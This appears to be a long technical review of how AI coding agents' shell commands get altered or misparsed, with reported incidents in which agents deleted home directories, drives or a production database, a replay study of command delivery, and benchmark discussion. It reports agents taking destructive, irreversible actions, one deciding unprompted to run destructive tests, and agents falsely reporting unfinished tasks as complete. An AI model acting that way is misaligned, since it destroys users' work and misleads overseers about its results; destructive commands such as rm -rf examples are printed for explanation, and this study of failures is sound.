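| `sed -i 's/old/new/' f.txt` | edits the file | takes the edit as a backup ending and `f.txt` as the edit, and fails |
| `sed -i '' 's/old/new/' f.txt` | takes the edit as a file name and reports an error | edits the file |
| `sed -i -e 's/old/new/' f.txt` | edits the file | edits the file and leaves a backup called `f.txt-e` |
| `sed -i.bak 's/old/new/' f.txt` | edits the file and keeps a backup | edits the file and keeps a backup |

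Most of these mistakes produce an error that a model can act on, but a trailing slash in a copy command can put files in the wrong place without an error. If the folder `backup` exists, `cp -R src/ backup` on Linux puts the folder `src` inside it. On macOS, the slash means the contents of `src`, so the command puts the files directly into `backup` and overwrites any files already there with the same names.

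## Reported accidents in which an agent deleted the wrong files

Since mid-2025, users of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor and Google Antigravity have reported that an agent deleted a home directory, a drive or a folder of work during an ordinary task. Most of these accounts began as forum or social media posts. Most of the causes that users and vendors give are predictable from the parsing rules: a tilde, a variable with the wrong value, quotes that two shells parse differently, and a missing folder.

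The damage a wrong command can do also depends on the harness's settings. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two such settings for Codex. The sandbox mode limits what a command can do, such as which folders it can write to. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask the user before acting. With no sandbox and no approval step, a command runs immediately with all of the user's permissions.

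### A tilde in a list of folders

In December 2025 a Mac user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old code repository and lost most of the files on the machine. The user's Reddit post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, gives the command. Here it is with an invented user name:

```
as written      rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
rm receives     rm | -rf | tests/ | patches/ | plan/ | /Users/ana/
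```

The last argument is the home directory, which contained the desktop, documents and stored passwords. The guard in `rm` protects only the root directory, so it did not apply.

Willison (2025), quoting the explanation, noted that it came from Claude, which had found the command in the user's log. Its account of what the command did is easy to believe, because the shell's rules determine that. Why the model wrote `~/` is less clear. Claude's only explanation was that Claude Code had included it accidentally. The repository may have contained a stray folder named `~`, which a listing would have shown next to `tests/` and `plan/`. If so, the model had the right goal and made an error in generating the command, but nobody has confirmed this. The command alone does not show which permission settings were in force.

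An earlier report is easy to confuse with the December post. On October 21, 2025, the developer Mike Wolak filed issue 10077 in Claude Code's public bug tracker, about an `rm -rf` on Ubuntu under WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. Docker's *coding agent horror stories the rm rf incident* treats the two cases separately and adds that Wolak had not used the flag that skips permission prompts. (Docker sells container software, so it has an interest in such stories.) But Yurukusa, in *Claude Code Deleted a User's Entire Home Directory*, cites issue 10077 for an October accident in which Claude Code was cleaning up an old repository and ran `rm -rf ~/`. Those details match the December post. A reader of this merged account would count one accident instead of two and think the tilde caused Wolak's loss.

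An agent can also delete the wrong files using a full path that the shell doesn't need to expand. In August 2026, a developer using a Unix-style shell on a Windows machine asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the model expected paths of the form `C:\Users\`, apparently mistook the folder under `/c/Users/` for a misplaced backup, and ran `rm -rf` on it. Both forms refer to the same location, so the command deleted the user's whole profile. The command was quoted correctly, and the shell did not alter it. The model then wrote "Sorry, typo," but if the outlet's reading is right, it had misidentified the folder rather than mistyped the command.

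### Variables that held the home directory

On Linux and macOS, the variable `HOME` holds the path of the home directory, where many programs keep their settings. To keep a test away from the real settings, a developer can point `HOME` at a temporary folder and delete that folder afterwards. In July 2026 OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 sometimes tried this in Codex and then deleted the real home directory.

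OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" of Codex deleting files, according to a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex engineering, that Willison (2026) quoted on July 16. He said the deletions were most common when users had turned on full access and ran Codex with neither a sandbox nor auto review, an automatic check on risky actions. Sottiaux called the deletion an honest mistake by the model.

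The statement includes no command, but the shell's rules offer at least two routes to this error. In one, the model sets the variable for a single program:

```
HOME=/tmp/test ./run-tests     HOME is /tmp/test for this program only
rm -rf "$HOME"                 HOME is /home/ana again
```

A model can change `HOME` and still delete the original home directory in two ways. It can put the assignment in front of a program's name, where it lasts only as long as that program runs, and then delete `$HOME`. It can also set `HOME` in one tool call and delete `$HOME` in the next, after the harness has started a new shell in which `HOME` has its old value again. The quotes are right in both cases, and the guard `${HOME:?}` would not help because the variable is not empty.

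Matt Shumer, an AI investor and founder, suffered the best-known loss that month. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* dates it to July 10 and says that Shumer was using Codex's high-autonomy Ultra mode. According to the entry, a sub-agent used for review "misexpanded" the variable `$HOME` while it was cleaning up. Its command, `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, had deleted most of the files by the time Shumer stopped it. The recorded command contains the full path rather than `$HOME`. If the agent wrote it that way, the agent expanded the variable itself before the command reached the shell.

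Not every GPT-5.6 report from that week involves a variable. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) also lists a developer who lost a production database after the model decided on its own to run destructive tests. In that case the model made a bad decision rather than garbling a command. Vaughan writes that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode without a sandbox, while Sottiaux says only that this was "most commonly" the case.

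A reused variable caused another large loss in August 2026. The developer Sebastien Guillemot had asked Claude for a script that gives each agent its own folder under `/tmp`, the usual place for temporary files, and deletes it afterwards. As Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* tells it, the model started a safety review of its own script, and the harness judged the task risky enough to switch to an older model, Opus 4.8. That model tested whether the script would refuse to delete `/tmp` and the home directory. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录*, describes what followed. The test passed, and a cleanup step then deleted the test's temporary files using a variable name from the test itself. Reduced to its core, and with invented names, the sequence was:

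```
test step        target=/home/ana     the script refuses to delete it
cleanup step     rm -rf "$target"
rm receives      rm | -rf | /home/ana
```

Guillemot stopped the process but lost 700 GB and a week of work. `/tmp` was untouched.

*Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) reconstructs a Codex accident on Windows in which the deletion command came from the model's own safety instructions. Codex built a command for Git Bash that put the path of a log file where Bash expects a script, so Bash read the log as a series of commands. Anyone checking the original command would have seen a file name and no `rm`. The first record in the log contained the model's basic instructions, including examples of forbidden commands in Markdown backquotes. Bash executes text in backquotes, so it ran these examples, including `rm -rf $HOME`. The original command also discarded error messages and ignored the exit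 code, so nothing interrupted the deletion.

### A path that collapses between PowerShell and cmd.exe

The largest group of similar reports comes from Windows users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In the best-documented case, from June 15, 2026, a user asked the agent to move a project folder from the desktop to the D: drive. The agent moved the project successfully, then tried to delete the empty original folder and erased about 200 GB from the C: drive. The user had saved Cursor's database before reinstalling Windows, and published the exact command from it in *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*.

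The command called `cmd.exe` from PowerShell. `rmdir` deletes folders, `/s` includes everything inside them, and `/q` suppresses the request for confirmation. With a simpler path, Windows PowerShell 5.1 processes it as follows:

```
model writes            cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"C:\Users\ana\old\""
PowerShell parses       cmd | /c | rmdir /s /q \ | C:\Users\ana\old\
PowerShell passes on    cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \" C:\Users\ana\old\
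cmd.exe runs            rmdir /s /q \ C:\Users\ana\old\
```

The model escaped the inner quotes with backslashes, which have no special meaning in PowerShell, so the quote after the first backslash ends the string and the path becomes a separate argument. PowerShell puts new quotes around the piece that contains spaces. `cmd.exe` removes the first and last quotes after `/c` and runs what remains. `rmdir` then has two targets, and the first is a lone backslash, which on Windows means the root of the current drive. If the model had used PowerShell's escape character, the backquote, the inner quotes would have stayed in the string and `rmdir` would have received only the folder.

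The recorded output fits this trace. It consists of about 95 KB of "access denied" messages for paths such as `\PROGRA~1\CMAKE_~1\...`, which start with a backslash instead of a drive letter. `rmdir` would print paths in this form if its target had been `\`.

Cursor's staff confirmed in reply to the June report that nested quotes in such a command can send the deletion to a different folder. In another thread, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, they wrote that the path "can collapse to the drive root". They had already called this a known class of bug in *Cursor wiped out my hard disk*, a report about the older version 3.1.17.

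In several reports, the agent ran the destructive command after an earlier attempt had run into trouble. In *Agent ran rmdir /s /q on Windows and deleted user profile data*, the agent tried PowerShell's `Remove-Item`, which failed because a file was in use, and then turned to `cmd /c rmdir`. In *Agent wiped D*, the agent could not delete a program that was still running, and its next command erased about 80 GB. In *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, the loss followed a normal cleanup that could not remove a leftover build folder. The user later put that loss at 178 GB. According to *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, a user on a production server typed only "sync", and the agent ran into a permission problem while synchronizing the repository. It then removed about 250 GB on May 13, 2026. Cursor was running with administrator rights, so it could reach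 most system files.

The commands ran under different approval settings. In the June case, auto-run was on, and Cursor ran the `rmdir` command without asking the user. One step earlier, it had asked the user to approve a single file deletion, which went through its separate tool for deleting files. The user who lost 178 GB had chosen Auto-review, the current default according to Cursor's staff, and the command still ran without asking. Staff also wrote in *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C* that shell commands had no sandbox on Windows yet.

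The same error occurred with Codex. In February 2026 a user asked it for a PowerShell script to remove Python's cache folders, and the script erased the contents of the F: drive. Gizmochina's *single character in ai generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) reports that a call to `cmd /c` contained the same escaped quotes and that the path shrank to a single backslash. Notebookcheck also notes that PowerShell needed a backquote to escape the quotes.

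### Google Antigravity and the model's own explanation

A similar accident in late 2025 is much less well explained. A photographer building a small image-sorting program with Antigravity, Google's programming environment for agents, asked the agent to clear a cache, and it deleted the whole D: drive. How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone's entire drive* (2025) gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\` and the cause as a path parsing error, but both come from the model's own review of the logs. Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* quotes the model as saying it had "incorrectly targeted the root" of the drive, which describes the outcome but not the cause. If the model wrote `d:\`, it chose the wrong path. If it wrote the full path of the cache folder with badly escaped quotes, parsing reduced that path to the drive root, as in the Cursor cases. Only the text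 of the original tool call could show which happened.

The settings are a little clearer. The user's own video title mentions Turbo mode, in which Antigravity runs commands without asking.

In July 2026 another Antigravity user lost the contents of the C: drive after telling the agent to delete the working folders from its session. *CRITICAL BUG*, the user's report on Google's forum, quotes the model identifying the command as `rmdir /s /q \`. The lone backslash suggests the quoting error from the Cursor cases, though the evidence is again the model's account. The report is also inconsistent about approval, since it first attributes the deletion to automatic execution and later describes a user who had grown used to clicking "approve".

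### Files moved into a folder that was missing

In the oldest of these cases, from July 2025, files were lost without a deletion command. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. According to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), Gemini ran `mkdir` to create the folder but did not detect that the command had failed. It then moved the files one by one, and nearly all of them disappeared.

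Like `mv`, the Windows command `move` renames a file when the destination folder is missing. It receives two strings, a source and a destination, and nothing in the second marks it as a folder or as a new file name, so the program looks at the disk. On a single drive, moving and renaming are the same operation underneath, because the file's contents stay where they are and only its entry in a folder changes. A missing folder is therefore no reason for an error. With invented names, the sequence in Gupta's analysis looks like this:

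```
mkdir "..\new project"         fails, so no folder exists
move a.py "..\new project"     a.py becomes a file called "new project"
move b.py "..\new project"     b.py replaces that file
move c.py "..\new project"     c.py replaces it again
```

Only the contents of `c.py` survive. Overwriting without a warning requires one more condition, because `move` normally asks before replacing a file when a person types the command at a prompt, but not when it runs in a batch file.

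Gemini's account was less useful than Gupta's. In the passage Slashdot quotes, Gemini described its actions as "gross incompetence" and pointed to the `mkdir` command. But it also told Gupta that it could not find the files, and it tried to recover them from the folder that had never existed. Gupta used the documented behavior of `move` to explain the loss, and observed that the agent never checked whether the folder existed. With the Unix command `mv`, a slash at the end of the destination would have produced an error instead, because the slash requires the destination to be a folder.

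### How much a case report can establish

Reports like these are enough to show that a mechanism occurs outside a laboratory. The June command from Cursor's database, its output and the parsing rules are consistent enough to leave little doubt. The reports also show how much one command can destroy, and how fast. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports such an allegation against Claude Code. Deletion at that rate leaves a user little time to react. First estimates of the damage are less reliable. The Antigravity user who lost the C: drive first wrote that decades of files were unrecoverable, but later recovered most of them from cloud copies.

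Case reports cannot show how often these failures happen. People write about losing a drive, but they may never notice that a commit message lost two quotation marks. Nobody knows how many commands ran without harm for each one that failed. OpenAI's "handful of reports" is a count of complaints, and Cursor's long list of threads partly reflects how many people use Cursor on Windows and post on its forum.

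The cause is also uncertain when the only account of it comes from the model. After an accident, the model has only the session transcript, which has a gap between the command and its result. It generates an explanation to fit this record, and a plausible but wrong cause can fit as well as the true one. Some explanations do hold up, such as the one in the June case, where the Cursor agent wrote in its reasoning directly after the deletion that a quoting problem had made `rmdir` delete the root of the `C:` drive. That explanation is credible because the stored command and output support it. Even so, the user had another model, GLM-5.2, search the saved database, and could then publish the evidence for others to check.

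People also misjudge causes. In *Possible stale Cursor sandbox state after CLI exit contributed to deletion*, a user who had lost a workspace suspected leftovers from Cursor's sandbox. Cursor's staff replied that a different agent program had run `rm -rf "$TMPDIR"`, and that the sandbox never sets `TMPDIR`, a variable that normally holds the path of a folder for temporary files. Cursor has an interest in that answer, but the user can check it by looking for the command in the other program's log.

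### Fixes and newer reports

OpenAI announced safeguards soon after Sottiaux's statement. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists three: instructions not to reuse system variables such as `HOME`, stricter automatic checks on risky deletions, and safety training for the model. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) adds that Codex now verifies the target before deleting anything. Both are brief secondhand summaries, and neither explains how the check determines what a command will delete.

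Claude Code has a built-in check meant to stop deletions of the home directory, the project folder or the root directory, even when the user has turned off permission prompts. Anthropic widened the check in October 2026 because it missed some deletions inside nested shell commands, according to Windows Forum's *Claude Code 2.1.288 Fixes Dangerous rm Bypass, but npm Stable Lags* (2026). When the article appeared, the version labeled `stable` on npm, which distributes JavaScript packages, reportedly still lacked the fix.

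Cursor's staff were still tracking the quoting problem when the user of version 3.17.21 lost the D: drive, and they gave no date for a fix. They recommend approving every shell command and turning on File-Deletion Protection, which they say mainly catches `rm` and does not cover every quoting variant. They also agreed with a user that approval works poorly against this problem, because the command looks fine until the path collapses.

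Such reports have continued with newer models. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a bug report about Codex with GPT-6 Sol, lasertiger claims a loss of more than $10,000. Systemd is the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. Destroying it goes well beyond a request to reboot, but that alone does not show whether the model chose the wrong action or the shell did something the model did not intend.

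## What recorded agent sessions show about commands changed in delivery

Recorded sessions are a better guide than accident reports to how often a command changes on its way to a program, because they contain every command an agent wrote, including those that caused no visible trouble. But they don't include the text that each program on the delivery path received. In October 2026 Yang and colleagues supplied this text by taking commands from developers' real sessions and sending them down the delivery path again, stopping just before the commands would have run.

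### Intent-execution correspondence

The researchers call the property they measure intent-execution correspondence. A command has it if the action that runs is the one the command means under the rules in the tool's description. For a shell command, the action consists of the program, its arguments in order, operators such as `&&`, the working folder, the relevant environment variables and any input fed to the program. Let `a` be this intended action, and let `r_i` be the action that the receiver at hop `i` gets when it parses its input. The path corresponds if `r_i = a` at every hop. If not, the first divergence is the earliest hop at which the two differ:

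```
FD = min { i : r_i ≠ a }
```

The correspondence test compares what the shell received with the command the model emitted, rather than with the user's goal. This distinguishes quotes dropped by the harness from quotes the model left out, but it misses generation errors. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to deploy code to production. The agent joined its first two commands with `&&` in a version of PowerShell that rejects the operator, and the line failed. That command would still pass the test, since PowerShell received exactly what the model wrote. Measuring such errors requires a different design, such as the controlled tests in which Li and colleagues replay fixed model replies.

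### Observing a command without running it

Rerunning old commands would be dangerous, and the results would not show what each hop had received. Yang and colleagues therefore use what they call a witness, a small program that replaces the one that would act and reports the text it receives.

Bash reads the file named in the variable `BASH_ENV` before it executes a command passed to it as text, so the researchers put the witness for Bash in that file. The harness wraps the command as usual, and the operating system passes it to Bash, which reads the witness first. The witness reports the command and keeps it from running. For PowerShell, the researchers parse the script without executing it, then start each call to an outside program separately, with a stand-in that records its argument list. This covers only arguments written out in full, because the value of a variable is unknown until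 the script runs.

The researchers then check whether the received text still means the same thing as the original by running both through the receiver's own parser and comparing the results. For Bash they compare operators, words and the contents of here-documents, and for an ordinary program they compare argument lists. Comparing characters would give false alarms. In Bash, for example, `"a\\b"` and `"a\b"` are the same word, so a harness that turns one into the other does no harm.

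Here is a change that does matter. Git Bash merges pairs of backslashes, as described earlier, and a model may use a here-document to write a settings file in JSON:

```
model writes     cat > app.json <<'EOF'
                 {"log": "C:\\temp\\new"}
                 EOF

Bash receives    cat > app.json <<'EOF'
                 {"log": "C:\temp\new"}
                 EOF
```

The second version is still valid JSON, but `\t` now stands for a tab and `\n` for a line break. `cat` writes the file and returns zero. The mistake becomes apparent only when another program looks for a folder with a tab in its name.

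To test the comparison method, the researchers had two annotators judge pairs of sent and received texts without seeing the method's results. The method matched the reference labels on all 115 pairs on which the annotators agreed. Comparing strings wrongly flagged 15 of the 35 unchanged pairs as changed. The researchers also made 297 altered versions of Bash commands. Bash executed 262 of them differently from the original, and the method detected all 262.

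### How often commands changed on Windows

The main collection contains 47,828 shell calls from 261 sessions, in which six developers at one company used Claude Code and Codex on Windows over 11 weeks. The calls went through Git Bash or Windows PowerShell 5.1. Yang and colleagues did not create any of the sessions for the study, and they left out the developers' work on the study itself.

The researchers focused on "exposed" calls, which contain something the path might change. A Bash call is exposed if it has a here-document, a pair of backslashes or at least 1,000 characters. A PowerShell call is exposed if it starts an external program with a literal argument that is empty or contains a double quote, a backslash or white space. They applied these criteria to each call's text before replaying it.

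| Path | Exposed calls | Changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code to Git Bash | 7,491 | 902 | 12.0% |
| Claude Code to PowerShell 5.1 | 2,407 | 125 | 5.2% |
| Codex to PowerShell 5.1 | 2,084 | 172 | 8.3% |
| All | 11,982 | 1,199 | 10.0% |

The 12.0% is therefore a share of the Bash calls that carry code, escape sequences or long text. The 902 changed calls are 2.8% of all 32,259 Bash calls in the sessions. For all shell calls together, the figure is 2.5%. No Bash call outside the exposed group changed in the replay. But nearly a quarter of the Bash calls were exposed, including those an agent uses to write programs and settings files. Every call of 8,000 characters or more changed, as did 67.0% of the calls with a pair of backslashes.

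Of the 663 calls with merged backslashes that ran in the sessions, 535 (80.7%) returned no error. By contrast, all 11 truncated commands that the replay identified among those that ran had failed with an error. In PowerShell, 196 of the 297 changed calls lost a double quote inside a value, and 127 reached the program with a different number of arguments. The researchers give no figure for the damage done by changes that returned no error. Some may have spoiled a file, while others may only have made a search return nothing.

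The replay probably undercounts commands that exceeded Git Bash's length limit. Claude Code adds lines around a command, and their length varies between sessions. The researchers used the shortest wrapper, so a command that fitted under the limit in the replay could have exceeded it in the original session. But 227 of the 902 changes never took effect, because in the last three weeks the researchers' repair tool, INTACT, was delivering Bash commands in files.

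A much larger uncertainty comes from the small number of people. All the exposed Bash calls come from 39 sessions, 30 of which contained at least one changed call. One developer who writes many regular expressions, or who often has an agent work on files with Windows paths, could shift the rate considerably. Two developers from outside the company also contributed Windows sessions, and only 7 of their 657 exposed calls (1.1%) changed, all silently. The study is strong evidence that these faults occur in ordinary work, but its 12.0% rate is a poor estimate of anyone else's rate.

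The software has also changed. Newer versions of PowerShell pass most arguments correctly, and since spring 2026 Claude Code has automatically detected more kinds of PowerShell 7 installation, according to Anthropic's *Week 18* (2026). Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a feed that republishes vendors' notes, lists a more direct fix in version 2.1.335, which appeared there on December 3. On the Pro and Max subscription plans, Claude Code now either delivers long Bash commands whole on Windows or refuses them with a message. The entry mentions only length, but merged backslashes accounted for 663 of the 674 changed Bash calls that ran.

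### Linux, and harnesses that type

On Linux, a harness usually passes each command to Bash as a single argument. All 1,779 calls from four harnesses that did this arrived as written, as did 4,012 calls from nine developers on a shared machine and 161,214 Codex calls from the outside developers. Linux keeps arguments separate, so no program parses the command before Bash does, and a larger sample would presumably give the same result.

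Commands changed on Linux only where the harness processed the text first or passed it to another shell. SWE-ReX, a program that runs commands for agents, splits a command and rejoins the parts with semicolons. This changed 13 commands in the researchers' test collections, 12 of them silently. The tested version of OpenHands escapes special characters, which changed 34 commands, 29 of them silently. Terminus-2 types its commands into an interactive Bash and has the problems with tabs and exclamation marks described earlier. Terminus-2 and a related harness, Terminus-KIRA, have public logs on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of terminal tasks for agents. In those logs, the researchers found changed keystrokes in 137 of 4,356 scored runs, or 3.1%.

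Yang and colleagues searched 203,710 public recordings of agent sessions for `event not found`, the error Bash gives when history expansion fails. The error appeared in 1,532 of the 113,674 recordings from harnesses that type commands into an interactive Bash shell, and in none of the 90,036 from harnesses that pass commands to a non-interactive one.

A separate test used 20 difficult strings and the recorded calls. Each of ten harnesses changed at least one of these strings or calls on at least one platform, as did 10 of 22 servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Whenever a harness changed one of the test strings, it still reported success.

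### Delivery errors that look like the model's mistakes

When a changed command does produce an error, the message is usually misleading. If Git Bash truncates a long command in the middle of a quoted string, Bash reports an unmatched quote. The error seems to refer to the command the model wrote, but every quote in that command is closed.

To separate the causes, Yang and colleagues first check the model's text with the interpreter that should have received it, with execution turned off. If the text does not parse, the model made a generation error. If it does, they deliver it again through the witness and attribute any difference to the path. They also attribute an error to the path if it occurs on a line beyond the end of the model's text, because the harness must have added that line. The remaining errors come from another interpreter that the command starts, such as Python.

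Of the 47,828 calls on Windows, 426 returned a Bash or Python parse error.

| Source of the parse error | Calls |
|---|---|
| Delivery, truncated command | 253 |
| Delivery, merged backslashes | 46 |
| Delivery, quote left open by the wrapper | 7 |
| Generation | 84 |
| A further interpreter started by the command | 36 |

Delivery thus caused 306 of the 426 errors, or 72%. This share covers only parse errors, which truncated commands tend to produce. Most failed commands fail for other reasons, such as a failing test. The share also depends heavily on one fault in Git Bash. Without the truncated commands, delivery would account for 53 of the remaining 173 errors, or 31%, so the December fix may already have lowered the share for many users.

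The researchers then tested Who&When, a published method in which a language model reads the transcript of an agent's failure and identifies the responsible agent and step. They used 102 failures from the same sessions. According to the reference labels, which mostly came from two human annotators, delivery had caused 56 of these. The simplest version of Who&When, which reads the whole transcript at once, attributed 97 of the 102 failures to the model and identified none of the 56. A version that reads the transcript step by step identified 29, but wrongly attributed 20 of the other 46 failures to delivery, which is little better than guessing. The witness method identified 54 of the 56 and wrongly attributed one other failure to delivery.

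The researchers sampled failures separately from each group of their own method's verdicts, so 56 of 102 does not estimate the share of all failures caused by delivery. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024. When a long command fails with an unmatched quote, a stronger model might identify Git Bash's length limit as a possible cause, but this would still be a guess, because the transcript does not contain the text that Bash received.

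The same gap affects research on why agents fail. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 recordings of agents at work on Terminal-Bench. They concluded that most failures stem from epistemic errors (errors in what the model knew or believed), which typically begin within the first few steps. Two of their three harnesses were OpenHands and Terminus-2, both of which can alter a command before Bash reads it. In a transcript, some of those alterations would look like the model's misunderstanding. But if the 3.1% from the Terminus leaderboard runs is any guide, reclassifying them would not overturn the conclusion. The same kind of analysis could be less accurate on Windows.

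### What agents did after a changed command

In the Windows sessions, the agent recovered from 162 of the 306 delivery errors by retrying, which took between two and eight steps. It gave up on 30 after further attempts and did not retry the other 114. Some of those may have done no lasting harm, since an agent can drop a command and reach its goal another way. Each call that finally succeeded used 3.9 times as many tokens (the units of text users pay for) as one clean request.

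Retrying is a poor remedy because the model changes the part of the command that was already right. Yang and colleagues had 15 models repair a small program and run `test_app (v2) & more.py`, the test file from the earlier Aider example. The harness started PowerShell the same way Aider does. Thirteen models quoted the file name correctly in their first command, but the first command failed in all 45 runs. The models needed two to seven steps in total, and the median model used 1.8 times as many tokens as it did for the same task on Linux.

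A second task used the same launch but gave the model no error to react to. Thirteen models had to make a git commit with a message that contained quotation marks, three times each. With an invented message, the command goes through these steps:

```
model writes         git commit -m 'Fix "undo" button'
harness builds       powershell.exe -Command git commit -m 'Fix "undo" button'
PowerShell parses    git commit -m 'Fix undo button'
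git receives         git | commit | -m | Fix undo button
```

Every model wrote a correct command, but only 1 of the 39 runs ended with the intended message in the repository. In 19 runs, the agent reported that it had finished even though the message was wrong. Git normally prints the first line of the stored message, so the agent could have detected the missing quotes in that output. Detecting them would not have been enough to fix the message, because the usual ways of adding quotes also fail on this path.

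Agents also often falsely claimed to have completed tasks in a larger set, which the researchers built from changes they had seen in real sessions. Each task has a risky version and a harmless version that differ in one piece of text. The risky text triggers a change on certain paths. Of the 949 runs that failed on the risky versions and on a few multi-line programs, agents reported 665 (70.1%) as completed.

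That figure includes runs that failed for reasons unrelated to delivery. The four models, qwen3-coder-plus, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Hermes 3, date from 2024 and 2025. Current models may check their work more often, but an agent that relies on exit codes has no reason to suspect a change if the command still exits successfully. Telling these older models how the harness had altered their command did not help them significantly.

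Delivery can also change which of two models scores higher. On 135 multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-72B answered 29 more than Hermes 3 when the tools received their arguments directly as JSON. When the same calls went through Windows PowerShell, Hermes 3 answered two or three more than Qwen, depending on how the harness started the shell.

Even the task description can be cut short before it reaches the agent. The researchers passed 46 Terminal-Bench instructions to Qwen Code, another programming harness, as a command-line argument on Windows, and 33 of them were cut off at the first line break. They ran ten tasks this way, and every run scored zero. With the instruction in a file, the agent passed 6 of 30 runs, about the same as the 7 of 30 on Linux.

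### Bug reports as a second source

Public bug reports cover far more users than six developers at one company. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) classified 3,864 reports of bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI that the projects had closed by December 12, 2025. Yang and colleagues cite the study's figure of 25.0% for problems of command execution. However, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues sorted each report in several ways, and the share that concerns commands depends on which classification is used.

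| Basis of classification | Category | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the software with the bug | Command execution and monitoring | 963 | 25.0% |
| What the user notices | Command execution | 492 | 12.7% |
| Root cause | Command execution and parsing | 262 | 6.8% |

The 25.0% covers a whole layer of the software, including sandboxes, build systems and dependency installation. A sandbox that fails to start would count, even though no command has changed. The root-cause category is more relevant here, but 95 of its 262 reports concern the control of running processes. The other 167, or 4.3% of all reports, involve parsing, arguments or shell syntax. Another 118 reports concern differences between shells, which Zhang and colleagues classify as a compatibility problem. They did not reproduce any of the bugs and inferred the location of each from the discussion.

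Like the accident reports, these figures are counts of complaints rather than of commands. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers tend to report failures that block their work and to tolerate bad output that doesn't block it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, looked for bugs that appear only when the model produces a particular response and the harness handles it badly. They searched the issue trackers of Codex, Gemini CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. Of the 3,037 issues with enough discussion to judge, 255 (8.4%) qualified. The most common symptom was a silent error, in 108 reports, but half of those came from models that ignored an instruction, which has nothing to do with delivery.

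The 62 reports about unexpected tool arguments are more relevant, though they cover many tools besides the shell. Only 9 describe a silent error, and most of the rest involve a crash, a visible error message or endless retries. In the recorded Windows sessions, four out of five backslash changes were silent. The two samples differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but this contrast would be expected if people mainly report the errors they can see.

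One of these reports, issue 3037 for Gemini CLI, shows how hard it can be to assign fault. The model produced a commit message with a word in backquotes. When the harness passed the message to git through a shell, the shell treated the word as a command and dropped it from the message. Chen and colleagues attribute the error to the harness because the message was a valid string. Under the correspondence test, the answer depends on what the model emitted. If it wrote a complete Bash command with the message in double quotes, the shell carried out the command as written, and the model made a generation error. If it supplied only the message and the harness built the command around it, the harness changed the message in delivery.

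Users and developers disagree about such cases. In 168 of the 255 issues, users complained about the harness or proposed a change to it. The projects accepted a harness change in 62 issues, and developers blamed the model in 39. The ratio was higher for unexpected tool arguments, with 22 accepted changes to 5 issues blamed on the model. Many of these changes make the harness check a model's arguments before acting on them. For example, Gemini CLI now rejects a request to read a file if the path is missing, instead of crashing.

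## Controlled tests of how well models write shell commands

Recorded sessions are a poor guide to how often models write correct commands, because the tasks differ between sessions and usually nobody wrote down the right result. A benchmark gives each model the same tasks and marks the answers. Marking is the difficult part, because a wrong command can look much like a right one and also exit with status zero.

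### From comparing text to checking results

*NL2Bash* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2018) contains 9,305 pairs of an English description and a matching Bash command. Because a description can have many correct commands, the researchers paid three freelancers who knew shell scripting to judge each system's answers. The best system's first answer was right 36% of the time. Human judging is slow, and people who know the shell still make mistakes. One of the paper's examples is a request to find every `.java` file containing `TODO` in a whole folder tree. The paper lists `grep -l "TODO" *.java` as an answer, but the shell expands `*.java` only to files in the top folder.

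Comparing an answer automatically with a reference command is faster but much less accurate. A common measure, BLEU, counts the short word sequences that two texts share. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on 300 pairs of equivalent commands and 300 pairs of commands for different tasks. BLEU identified only 39% of the equivalent pairs. GPT-4 identified 51% when it read the commands without running them. When the researchers ran the commands and also gave GPT-4 the output, it identified 91%, and its accuracy over all 600 pairs was 95%. Equivalent commands can have different outputs. For example, `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` both report the size of the current folder, but in different units.

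A harmful command can also pass a text comparison. `rm -r build output` and `rm -r "build output"` contain the same words but delete different things. In tests by Westenfelder and colleagues, a small Llama model answered a request to delete empty folders with almost exactly the reference command, then added `rm -f /dev/null`. This addition deletes a special file where many programs send unwanted output, and it broke the test environment.

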